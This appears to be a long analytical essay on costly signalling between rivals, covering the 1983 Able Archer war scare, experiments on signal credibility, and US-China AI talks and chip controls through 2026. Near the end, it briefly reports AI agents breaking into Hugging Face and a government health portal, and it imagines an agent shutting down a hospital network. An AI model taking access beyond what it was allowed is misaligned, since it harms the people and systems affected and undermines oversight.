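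The Advisory Board reopened the matter after reading Perroots's memorandum. Its staff interviewed more than 75 American and British officials and used information that analysts had lacked in 1984, especially from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain and defected in 1985. The board concluded that some Soviet leaders had genuinely feared a surprise attack, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". The government declassified the report in 2015 after a 12-year effort by the National Security Archive. Nate Jones and his colleagues there took it as confirmation that the war scare was real (National Security Archive, 2015). When Perroots's memorandum came out, Kaplan (2021) wrote in *Apocalypse Averted* that the two sides had come closer to nuclear war than historians had known.

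Miles replies that nearly all of this evidence shows what Western officials believed about Moscow. Sources from the Warsaw Pact itself point the other way:

- East German officers knew the script of the exercise beforehand, and they reported that it did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation.
- Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war.
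- The Politburo's meetings on November 15 and 24 dealt mostly with domestic matters, although it had held an emergency meeting after the Korean airliner was shot down.
- Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said that the exercise never came to its attention. Several senior officers also denied that they had expected an attack.
- In July 1981 Andropov had told the East German security chief that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one. They were "not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them", he said.

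Miles also cites the case of Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch on September 26, 1983, when Soviet satellites signaled incoming American missiles. Petrov judged the warning a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once. People who expected an attack would have been slower to dismiss the warning.

The Politburo's silence is strong evidence that Soviet leaders did not consider striking first, since such a decision would have had to go through them. It is weaker evidence about the air force commanders who ordered the alert, because they could have worried enough to arm aircraft without consulting the country's leaders. The officers' later denials also call for caution, because few generals would want to admit that a routine exercise had frightened them.

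Miles's argument from the timing of the alert is less secure. He writes that the alert ended on November 9, just as the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, and that frightened commanders would have kept it going. But Perroots described photographs from about that date showing armed fighters still on alert, and according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's account of the board's findings, the halt in flying lasted until November 10.

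Miles's argument about Gordievsky is stronger. Many Western accounts cite one another and lead back to Gordievsky's recollections, and even he later called the exercise "not a cause of urgent concern". But the evidence for the air alert comes from intercepted signals rather than from him, and Perroots noted that Gordievsky knew nothing about the alert.

Later releases have not settled the question. The National Security Archive has drawn attention to a February 1984 article in a Soviet General Staff journal, in which the author complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell from preparations for large-scale aggression. This supports the view that officers were worried, but an army that wants more money also has reason to describe its enemy as dangerous. In a CIA report that the archive published in 2025, analysts admitted they did not know how far the scare was real and how far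 Soviet agencies had used it for their own ends.

Some claims are true under either interpretation. Soviet leaders feared that the United States was gaining military superiority, and their agents were looking for signs of a surprise attack. Soviet air units made unusual preparations during the exercise, and American commanders learned of some of them only afterward. There is no good evidence that the Politburo considered a nuclear strike. The dispute is mainly about how frightened the officials ranked between the agents and the Politburo were. The Soviet military records that might settle it remain closed.

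### How each side misread the other

KGB officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Gordievsky said that his London colleagues did not believe in the threat and ignored the instructions until they realized that Moscow was serious. He later thought that the reports they then sent might have added to the fear at headquarters. Sending a false alarm would have been safer for an officer than leaving out a sign that later proved real, because his orders were to report such signs.

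An invented example shows how such reports can mislead. Suppose that the chance of an attack is one in 1,000, and that a ministry's lights stay on late 90 percent of the time before an attack and 30 percent of the time otherwise. One report of late lights should raise the estimate only to 0.3 percent. If headquarters receives ten reports of equally weak signs and treats them as independent, it will put the chance at 98 percent. But a single ordinary cause, such as an annual exercise, could produce all ten signs, in which case they deserve little more weight than one.

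Soviet agents could see that nobody in the West was evacuating cities, but their list of attack indicators covered only evidence of war. The openness that Kydd expected to make democracies easy to read helps only if the receiver wants evidence of peace as much as evidence of war.

American officials made a different mistake. They knew the United States was not planning to attack, and many assumed Moscow knew it too. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that Soviet leaders could fear an American first strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. He also wondered why, if the fear was real, they had not raised it through diplomatic channels. Andropov had warned Averell Harriman, a former ambassador, in June 1983 that war could happen "through miscalculation", though he did not say he expected an American attack.

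McFarlane later recalled that Reagan saw two possible explanations for the reports of Soviet fear. Either the Soviets were strangely paranoid, and the United States could not let that bother it, or they were faking fear to extract concessions, which was even more reason to ignore them. So even real fear would not have changed American policy.

The Advisory Board thought this was the main failure. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation and judge how likely it was and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. In 1984 an analyst might reasonably have thought propaganda was the most likely explanation. But if the fear was real, dismissing it as propaganda could have contributed to a war, while the opposite mistake would have done little harm.

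Suppose that leaving the dummy warheads out of an exercise reduces its training value by 1 unit but prevents an expected loss of 50 units if the rival really fears an attack. Leaving them out is then worthwhile if the chance of real fear is above 2 percent, so the precaution can make sense even when a government thinks the rival is probably bluffing.

A good objection is that if a state gives way whenever its rival claims to be afraid, an expansionist rival will claim to be afraid all the time. Moscow did want to stop the new missiles, and a display of fear might have helped. The state can address this by choosing precautions that give a rival little reason to fake fear. Canceling the missile deployment would have given Moscow what it wanted whether or not it was afraid. Telling Moscow the dates of an exercise, or doing without dummy warheads, would have calmed Soviet leaders if they were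 afraid but given them almost nothing if they were pretending.

### Reagan's change of tone

On November 18, 1983, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that Washington ought to tell them "no one here has any intention of doing anything like that". McFarlane's recollection, from five years later, does not fit easily with this entry. The diary is better evidence of what Reagan thought that month, though he may well have alternated between sympathy and suspicion.

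On January 16, 1984, Reagan gave a conciliatory speech on relations with Moscow. He called for dialogue, said the two countries shared an interest in avoiding war, and imagined an ordinary Soviet couple and an ordinary American couple meeting and finding how much they had in common. Some scholars, notably Beth Fischer in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), credit the fears of that autumn with changing his policy. McFarlane denied this, saying that Reagan had always intended to build up American strength first and negotiate afterward, and that the speech was a natural step in that plan.

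The Soviet alert is unlikely to have prompted the speech. McFarlane could not remember hearing about the exercise while he was in office, and the Advisory Board found no mention of it in the president's daily intelligence briefings. Reagan expressed surprise when he read Casey's memorandum the following June. He was already worried about nuclear war for other reasons. One was a television film about its effects on a Kansas town, which had left him "greatly depressed" in October.

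The speech was cheap talk, and Moscow needed evidence it could check. Two days later, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, harshly attacked American policy.

### Advance notice of exercises

A CIA memorandum from March 1984, which the National Security Archive discusses, shows that some American officials thought it wise to warn Moscow about future nuclear exercises. Colin Powell, then a military assistant to the secretary of defense, cautioned that a worldwide nuclear exercise planned for that year could suggest that the United States intended to use its nuclear weapons.

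In Stockholm, 35 states had opened a conference on military confidence in Europe the day after Reagan's speech. In September 1986 they agreed to give 42 days' notice of land exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, to invite foreign observers if an exercise involved 17,000 troops or more, and to exchange calendars of the coming year's exercises. A state that suspected a violation could demand an inspection. The host had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours but did not have to accept more than three inspections a year.

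Notice of an exercise offers little reassurance on its own, because a state planning an attack can give it too. The Soviet Union had used exercises as cover before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Admitting observers and inspectors makes notice more informative, since an attacker that does so risks losing surprise, while a state that is only training loses some secrecy.

The Stockholm rules would have covered the large troop movements of Autumn Forge but probably not Able Archer, because it put so few soldiers in the field. They also did not cover independent naval and air operations like those that had probed Soviet defenses. The superpowers closed part of this gap in 1989 by agreeing to give each other 14 days' notice of one major exercise with strategic bombers each year.

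### Before doing something that looks like an attack

The events of 1983 suggest several checks a state can make before an exercise, a deployment or any other step its rival could mistake for preparation to attack.

1. **Find out what the rival treats as a warning.** Compare the plan with those signs, and ask someone who did not design it to argue that it is the start of an attack. The planners already know that it isn't.
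2. **Look at everything else happening at the same time.** In 1983 each American command ran its own operations, and the Advisory Board found that analysts had trouble matching them to Soviet reactions. The board also learned that some documents the United States fed to Moscow through double agents could have suggested that it was able and willing to strike first.
3. **Remove realistic details that the task does not need.** Staffs can practice sending nuclear orders without dummy warheads on the runway. Changing one feature at a time also helps, because a rival that knows last year's exercise will notice whatever is new.
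4. **Choose a date when an unusual reaction would be visible.** Perroots proposed moving Able Archer away from November 7, since a Soviet holiday and a Soviet alert could both keep aircraft on the ground.
5. **Tell the rival beforehand, and let it check.** Give the dates, the size, the new features and the point at which the activity will end. If senior leaders are staying out of it, say so. Where secrecy allows, admit observers.
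6. **Get intelligence to the people who have to react.** Decide in advance which signs would mean that the rival is alarmed, and make sure the local commander hears of them within hours. Perroots waited about a month for the report on Poland.
7. **Do not match the rival's alert automatically.** If American aircraft had armed for real in November 1983, Soviet officers would have seen one of the signs they had orders to look for. A commander may still have to protect his forces, but he can start with steps that do not also prepare them to attack.
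8. **Agree on who can stop the activity and who will call the rival.** A pause costs a few days of training. The caller should be able to describe what is happening in enough detail for the other side to verify it with its own satellites and radio intercepts.

Some of these checks conflict with military needs. A force that always announces its exercises cannot test how it would respond to a surprise attack, and observers may learn things that would help them in a war. A state can keep some drills unannounced if they are small, take place far from the border and leave out the weapons its rival fears most.

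## Checking whether the rival believes the signal

In 1983, many American officials wrongly assumed Moscow knew they were not planning to attack. A government that makes a concession can also wrongly assume that its rival believes the signal. The government knows what it gave up and how hard it was to get its own generals to agree, but the rival sees only the result. The government may then read the rival's continued caution as bad faith, or offer more concessions that fail for the same reason as the first.

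### What senders mean and what receivers infer

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, used controlled experiments to study both senders and receivers of signals. His doctoral thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), describes three such experiments. In two of them, one online and one in a laboratory, players acted as senders or receivers in a dispute. Quek randomly gave some senders high resolve, meaning a strong incentive to fight. A sender could back its threat with a sunk cost, and the receiver then decided whether to stay out of the dispute.

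Senders with high resolve were much more likely to pay, so payment was evidence of resolve. But receivers did not yield significantly more often to senders who had paid. In the third experiment, a survey, people did not find a threat significantly more believable when the sender had spent more on mobilizing its forces.

Other experiments in the thesis suggest what receivers pay attention to instead. People found a threat less believable if carrying it out would be expensive for the sender or if the sender's earlier conduct contradicted it. One test drew on the origins of the Korean War. The United States withdrew its combat troops from South Korea in 1949, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson left the country out when he described America's defense perimeter in Asia. People found a threat much more believable in an alternative history without the withdrawal and the speech.

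These receivers seem to have cared more about what the sender would want to do next than about what it had already spent. If governments reason the same way, a minister's hostile speech could undo much of the effect of a costly concession made in the same month.

The gap does not appear with every signal. In Quek's later survey on four kinds of cost, high sunk costs made a threat more believable, but low ones did not. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* asked Americans about a foreign leader who threatened to remove a US base by force and then did nothing. They expected the empty threat to lower his approval at home by 27 points if he led a democracy and by 30 if he was a dictator, a difference that was not statistically significant. So these respondents understood that the leader had tied his hands, but they did not see the threat as more binding for a democracy.

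All of these experiments concern threats. Receivers may be harder to convince when the signal is meant to reassure. *Quick on the Draw* found that Americans took even a small mobilization as hostile but did not believe that even a large troop withdrawal was conciliatory.

### Why the people who need reassurance learn least

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to remove about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, give up nearly all of its enriched uranium and admit inspectors, in return for relief from sanctions. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments about the deal on members of the American public. In standard models, every receiver sees a signal as equally costly, but the experiments suggest that how costly it seems depends on the receiver. People tended to accept evidence that fitted their general outlook and dismiss evidence that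 didn't, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals widened disagreement among Americans.

A widening gap in trust does not by itself prove bias. In the earlier example of two governments watching a troop withdrawal, the gap grew from 40 points to 49 although both reasoned perfectly.

The damage from motivated reasoning becomes clear over several signals. Suppose the more distrustful government first assumes that 20 percent of expansionist states would make a given withdrawal, but decides after each one that 60 percent would have. Three withdrawals then raise its trust from 0.1 to only 0.21, compared with 0.88 if it had kept its first estimate. It would need ten withdrawals instead of two to pass 0.6, the level of trust at which it is willing to cooperate.

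Yarhi-Milo and colleagues found that members of Israel's parliament differed a good deal in how credible they thought a signal was, and that the differences followed their foreign policy outlook rather than their military or political experience. The Iran experiments were about a deal that divided Americans by party, so some of the apparent distrust of Iran may have been distrust of President Obama. Still, both studies give a sender reason to worry when hawks govern its rival. A warm response from the rival's newspapers or opposition parties would then be very weak evidence of what its decision-makers believe.

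A sender can get around this problem by choosing concessions that work even on a receiver who thinks it is lying. A hawk who dismisses the motive for a tank withdrawal can still see that the tanks are gone and that an attack would take longer to prepare. If Goldfien is right about democracies, a hawk is harder to convince than a dove but better able to win over skeptical voters afterward, so waiting for a dove to take office is not clearly the better choice.

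### What leaders and intelligence agencies notice

Different parts of the same government also look at different evidence. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo used British and American archives to study how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on vivid information, above all their impressions of foreign leaders they had met. Intelligence agencies relied mostly on the rival's military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to count.

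After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler "could be relied upon" to keep his word. Reagan and Shultz warmed to Gorbachev after meeting him, while intelligence analysts kept pointing to the size of the Soviet forces. Personal impressions misled Chamberlain and served Reagan fairly well, so they are a poor guide without other evidence. But counting weapons is a slow way to detect a change of aims, because a government that has given up a plan of attack may take years to dismantle the army it built to carry it out.

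A sender has at least two audiences, the rival's leader and the leader's analysts. A friendly summit may persuade a president but not his analysts, and a quiet withdrawal of tanks may do the reverse. An autocrat who rarely meets foreigners gives up personal contact, one of the few kinds of evidence that leaders seem to trust.

Some receivers interpret every concession in a way that leaves their opinion of the rival intact. In *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), Ole Holsti coded more than 3,500 evaluations of the Soviet Union that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, made in public between 1953 and 1959. When Dulles thought Soviet policy had become less hostile, he tended to attribute the change to Soviet weakness or failure, and his low opinion of the Soviet Union itself hardly changed. When Moscow announced in May 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2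 million men, Dulles remarked that he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs.

Dulles may have talked tougher in public than he thought in private, because he had to hold allies together and satisfy a suspicious Congress. Historians who later read his papers found a more flexible man. Weakness was also a plausible explanation for friendly Soviet acts, as the later dispute over Gorbachev's cuts shows. But no Soviet act could have counted against Dulles's reasoning, because he took hostile acts as evidence of hostility and friendly ones as evidence of weakness.

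Probability theory can be used to check how a receiver updates its trust in a rival. Trust before an event must equal the average of its possible levels afterward, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose trust is 0.3 and the rival is equally likely to make a concession or refuse it. If a refusal would lower trust to 0.2, a concession must raise it to 0.4. A receiver who would trust the rival less after a refusal, but no more after a concession, is making an error whatever the rival's true aims.

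Trust can rise much less after good news than it falls after bad news. If the receiver thinks there is only a 10 percent chance of a mobilization in a given month, and one would cut its trust from 0.3 to 0.03, then a month without one should raise trust only to 0.33. So the Americans in *Quick on the Draw* were not necessarily wrong to react more strongly to bad news, though giving a large withdrawal no weight at all is harder to defend.

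### When good behavior is a response to incentives

A receiver's own policy can make a rival's cooperation harder to interpret. Many governments follow strict reciprocity, answering cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility. Haynes and Yoder (2024) argue in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* that this policy gives a hostile state a strong incentive to cooperate, so cooperation reveals less about whether a state is hostile. They conclude that encouraging good behavior conflicts with building trust, contrary to the usual view that strict reciprocity does both.

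Suppose a receiver can offer trade to a sender whose navy threatens disputed waters. Keeping the navy away lowers the sender's payoff by 10 if it is security-seeking and by 50 if it is expansionist.

| Receiver's policy | Trade if navy stays away | Trade if it does not | Security-seeking sender's gain from staying away | Expansionist sender's gain from staying away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocity | 100 | 0 | 90 | 50 |
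| Loose reciprocity | 60 | 40 | 10 | −30 |

Under the strict policy, both security-seeking and expansionist senders keep their navies away, so the receiver's waters stay calm but its trust in the sender doesn't change. Under the loose policy, only a security-seeking sender keeps its navy away, so the receiver learns which type it faces. But an expansionist sender then moves its navy in and still collects 40 in trade.

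Haynes and Yoder illustrate the tradeoff with British foreign policy before the First World War and apply it to relations between the United States and China. Neither policy is always better. A receiver that mainly needs to avoid trouble with the rival this year has reason to be strict. If it must soon decide whether to let the rival grow much stronger, learning the rival's aims early matters more, and it may accept some bad behavior to do so. It could also be strict about acts that might start a war and more lenient about smaller matters. But if it has induced ten years of good behavior, it should not treat that behavior as evidence of goodwill.

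### The order in which concessions arrive

Receivers also react to how a series of concessions unfolds. Han and Chadefaux (2026), in the unfinished working paper *Patterns of Cooperation and Public Opinion on Rapprochement*, describe a survey of 2,324 American adults in the summer of 2025. All respondents outside a control group read a scenario set in 2028 in which China, after talks with Washington, cut its artillery facilities in the South China Sea from 120 to 57 between May and December. Some read that the pace of the cuts was steady, uneven, rising or falling, while others read nothing about the pace. The control group read that there had been no talks and no cuts.

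The table gives average answers on a scale from −1 (everyone says "increase") to 1 (everyone says "decrease").

| What respondents read | Expected change in Chinese facilities next year | Preferred change in US ships in the area |
|---|---|---|
| No talks or cuts | −0.41 | −0.29 |
| Cuts, pace not described | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Steady cuts | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Uneven cuts | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Cuts that sped up | 0.48 | 0.25 |
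| Cuts that slowed down | 0.38 | 0.09 |

China's cuts affected support for withdrawing American ships more than the pace of the cuts did. Describing the pace as steady added almost nothing to that support, compared with not mentioning the pace. Describing it as uneven eliminated nearly all of the support, even though people who read that description still expected China to keep cutting. Perhaps they expected more cuts but weren't willing to rely on them.

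Respondents rewarded China less when its cuts slowed than when they sped up, even though the slowing cuts removed most of the facilities early and would have left American ships facing fewer of them throughout the autumn. A government that wants to make its largest cut first should therefore publish the whole schedule beforehand, so that the smaller cuts that follow look planned and not like second thoughts. These respondents were members of the public who had read a few paragraphs, however, and officials with satellite photographs may care more about how many guns are left.

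### A test for belief

A rival may fail to respond for several reasons. It may not have noticed the signal, or may not believe it. It may believe the signal but face generals or voters who will not let it respond. If it is expansionist, it may believe the signal and see a chance to take advantage. The sender can tell these reasons apart only if it has considered them before it acts, because afterward it can interpret almost any reaction as confirming its hopes or fears.

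Before sending the signal, the sender should:

1. **Name the people who have to believe it.** These may be the president's advisers, the general staff or a few members of a politburo.
2. **List the signs of belief.** Look for changes in the rival's military posture, in its internal debate and in its replies. Budget hearings and published threat assessments reveal some of a democracy's debate. In an autocracy, the sender may have to make do with military journals, promotions and deployments.
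3. **Estimate how likely each sign is if the rival believes the signal, and if it does not.** A sign that is equally likely either way is useless, however encouraging it looks.
4. **List the signs of exploitation separately.** Forces that move into the space the sender has left are the plainest.
5. **Set a date to review the evidence.** It should leave the rival time to finish a budget or a defense review.

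The receiver has its own preparation to do:

1. **Write down what an expansionist rival in this position would not do.** Estimate how likely each type of state would be to do it, allowing for motives such as a shortage of money or worn-out equipment.
2. **Write down what a refusal would mean.** If a refusal would lower trust, the concession has to raise it.
3. **Give the paper to someone outside the team that will judge the signal.** Afterward, change the estimates only because of new facts, and record what they were.
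4. **Keep most of the list private.** A rival that knows the test can stage a performance. Naming a test in public, as Eisenhower did with Austria, makes sense if passing it would be costly for an aggressor even with plenty of warning.

In an invented case, an autocracy and a democracy face each other across a strait. The democracy's trust, the probability it assigns to the autocracy being security-seeking, is 0.3. Its analysts write that 60 percent of security-seeking states and 10 percent of expansionist ones would scrap their newest landing ships in front of foreign observers. Their estimates already account for the autocracy's known shortage of money. Trust should rise to 0.72 if the autocracy scraps the ships and fall to 0.16 if it refuses.

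The autocracy scraps the ships. A skeptical minister says it did so only to save money, but the analysts can show him that their estimate already includes that motive. Then a satellite finds shipyards strengthening the decks of civilian ferries to carry tanks. This new fact means that an aggressor would sacrifice much less by scrapping the ships. The analysts now think 40 percent of expansionist states would have scrapped them, which lowers trust to 0.39. If the autocracy has an innocent reason for strengthening the ferries, it needs to explain quickly and let inspectors look.

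Suppose instead that there are no such ferries, and that the autocracy wants to know whether the democracy believed it. It began by thinking the chances were even. Six months later it checks its list:

| What the democracy did | Chance if it believed the signal | Chance if it did not | Effect on the odds of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left its anti-ship missiles on the coast | 70% | 95% | × 0.74 |
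| Published an assessment that invasion had become less likely | 50% | 10% | × 5 |
| Asked for a second inspection | 60% | 40% | × 1.5 |

Multiplying the three effects gives odds of about 5.5 to 1, or an 85 percent chance that the democracy believed the signal. This calculation assumes that the signs are independent. If one official who favors better relations both wrote the assessment and requested the inspection, the probability is lower.

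Without the list, the autocracy's generals would probably have pointed to the missiles and called the concession a failure. But even a democracy that believed the signal would often leave the missiles in place, because moving them takes time and the autocracy could build new ships. The autocracy does better to ask in talks what would allow the democracy to move the missiles than to scrap more ships in the hope of a clearer answer.

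## What the United States and China have signaled about AI

Since 2024, the United States and China have held official talks on AI, issued joint statements about it and restricted each other's access to the materials and chips needed for it. Each government wants to know whether the other seeks a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on rivals and keep that position. Neither has offered much reassurance, because a government seeking such an advantage might well have done most of the same things.

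### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. The two sides seem to have wanted to discuss different things. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the meeting focused on military uses of AI, while Fudan CGAIG, an AI governance center at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the subject as AI risks and global governance. The United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Afterward, the White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and China said it had protested American restrictions.

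Attending took a few days of each government's officials' time. A state seeking dominance would also have attended, if only to learn what worried its rival.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden gave up nothing, because this had been American policy since 2022. China had not made the commitment before, so Washington learned something new about its public position. But even a very ambitious ruler is unlikely to want a machine to decide whether he starts a nuclear war, and neither country can inspect the other's command system to check that humans remain in control.

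Little further cooperation followed the statement, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Suspicion about nuclear weapons and AI also continued. In May 2026, a commentary in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review complained that some people in the United States wanted to deploy nuclear-capable autonomous systems in the Asia-Pacific.

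### Two plans in one week

In July 2025, the two governments published AI plans three days apart. The Trump administration called its plan *Winning the Race* and wrote in the introduction that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. In Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, and China released an action plan for governing the technology globally.

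Talk of dominance requires no sacrifice, but it can still reduce trust if security-seeking governments are less likely to use it than expansionist ones. Suppose Beijing sees a 30 percent chance that Washington is security-seeking, and thinks 60 percent of security-seeking governments and 90 percent of expansionist ones would talk this way. Hearing such talk should lower its estimate to 22 percent. The drop is modest because American politicians also use such language to win votes and investment, and by "dominance" they may mean market share. China's 2017 AI plan also set a competitive goal, to become the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030.

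China's proposals sounded more cooperative, but China would have had good reasons to make them even if it wanted to dominate. A country that is behind gains from rules that slow the leader, and it can win friends by offering to share technology. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at its annual AI conference in July 2026. The 2025 proposals would have been more convincing if they had required China to admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories. American officials treated global governance as a threat. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI.

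### Selling and withholding chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The month before, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The controls reduce American companies' sales and Chinese developers' access to computing power, so they are more than cheap talk. They show how much Washington values its lead, but not what it would do with that lead, because it would impose them whether it feared Chinese AI weapons or planned to coerce China. The controls also weaken China, which gives Beijing reason to worry whatever it believes about American aims.

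The Trump administration later loosened the controls. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD, two American chipmakers, sell weaker chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December, Trump approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200. Giving up part of a lead could have been a costly signal of restraint, but there were other explanations. The government took a share of the money, and Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) noted that Nvidia had been lobbying the administration and Congress. A government seeking dominance might also have allowed the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said in July 2025 that the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

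Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia later that July over alleged security risks in one of its chips. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips. Chinese companies may also have doubted that Washington would keep allowing sales.

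On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. It took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

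Trump's own remarks that week were softer. Asked how hard to press Beijing, he said you would not want to "insult China just before you get there". He also told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This would do little to reassure a government that fears a permanent American lead, because selling chips only after they are out of date preserves that lead.

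China has used similar pressure. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, metals that the chip industry needs, with case-by-case review for their use in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. It suspended the controls within weeks as part of a trade truce. Both governments have shown that they can hurt the other's AI industry and that they are willing to stop in exchange for concessions. That may help them bargain, but it is poor evidence of restraint.

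### The September 2026 summit

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two leaders agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry announced it on May 19, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Xinhua report on the State Council's website. The White House had not formally announced it by then, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that Trump and Bessent had informally confirmed the plan.

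Xi paid a return visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and each government then published its own account. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text.

| Subject | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
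|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Beijing also reported that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

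The difference in names comes from Trump, who prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use his term, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept writing "artificial intelligence". This looks like a polite refusal. The difference could cause trouble later, because a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the system involved was too ordinary to count as super intelligence.

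The White House did not define an incident. It also did not say how the channel would work or which agencies would run it, as the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) pointed out. Before the summit, however, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, and Bessent mentioned out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by nongovernmental groups.

CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

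Nothing in the agreement would have deterred a state seeking dominance from signing it, because neither the talks nor the channel would slow that state down. The talks would give it a chance to learn about its rival's AI, and the channel would protect it from an accidental crisis.

### The November follow-up

Bessent described the American plans for the dialogue in a speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. Sharing test methods would be riskier than exchanging views, because a good test can reveal what a country's models can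 do.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, but he also urged caution. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed on minimum guardrails but did not list any.

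The next day, Bessent gave a more specific account. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the published Chinese account of what Xi said is about human control in general and does not mention the military. Neither side has explained what "involved" or "major" means, so "involved" could include an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute.

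It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue as a separate meeting. On the day of the summit, the Brazilian magazine Veja still expected officials to settle the details of the incident channel in the following days (*O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*).

Almost everything the two governments have promised each other about AI is therefore cheap talk. The promises also address accidents and loss of control more than dominance, so a government could keep a person in charge of every missile and still use its lead in AI to coerce its rival.

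### What an incident channel can do without trust

Cheap talk is more useful when both sides want the same thing, and even an expansionist state does not want to fight a war over an accident. During a test in 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. If an agent like these broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, the Chinese government would need to know quickly whether it was a deliberate attack.

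Suppose an American company's agent shuts down the hospital's network, and Beijing at first sees a 30 percent chance that Washington ordered the shutdown. The invented figures below show how the American response should change that estimate.

| What Beijing hears within hours | Chance after an accident | Chance after an attack | New estimate that it was an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical details that let the hospital stop the intrusion | 70% | 5% | 3% |
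| A denial without details | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| Nothing | 10% | 25% | 52% |

The detailed message works because an attacker would not want to send it. Beijing does not have to trust the sender, since its engineers can test whether the instructions stop the intrusion. In this example, an empty denial is slightly worse than silence because it is 3.5 times as likely after an attack as after an accident, compared with 2.5 times for silence.

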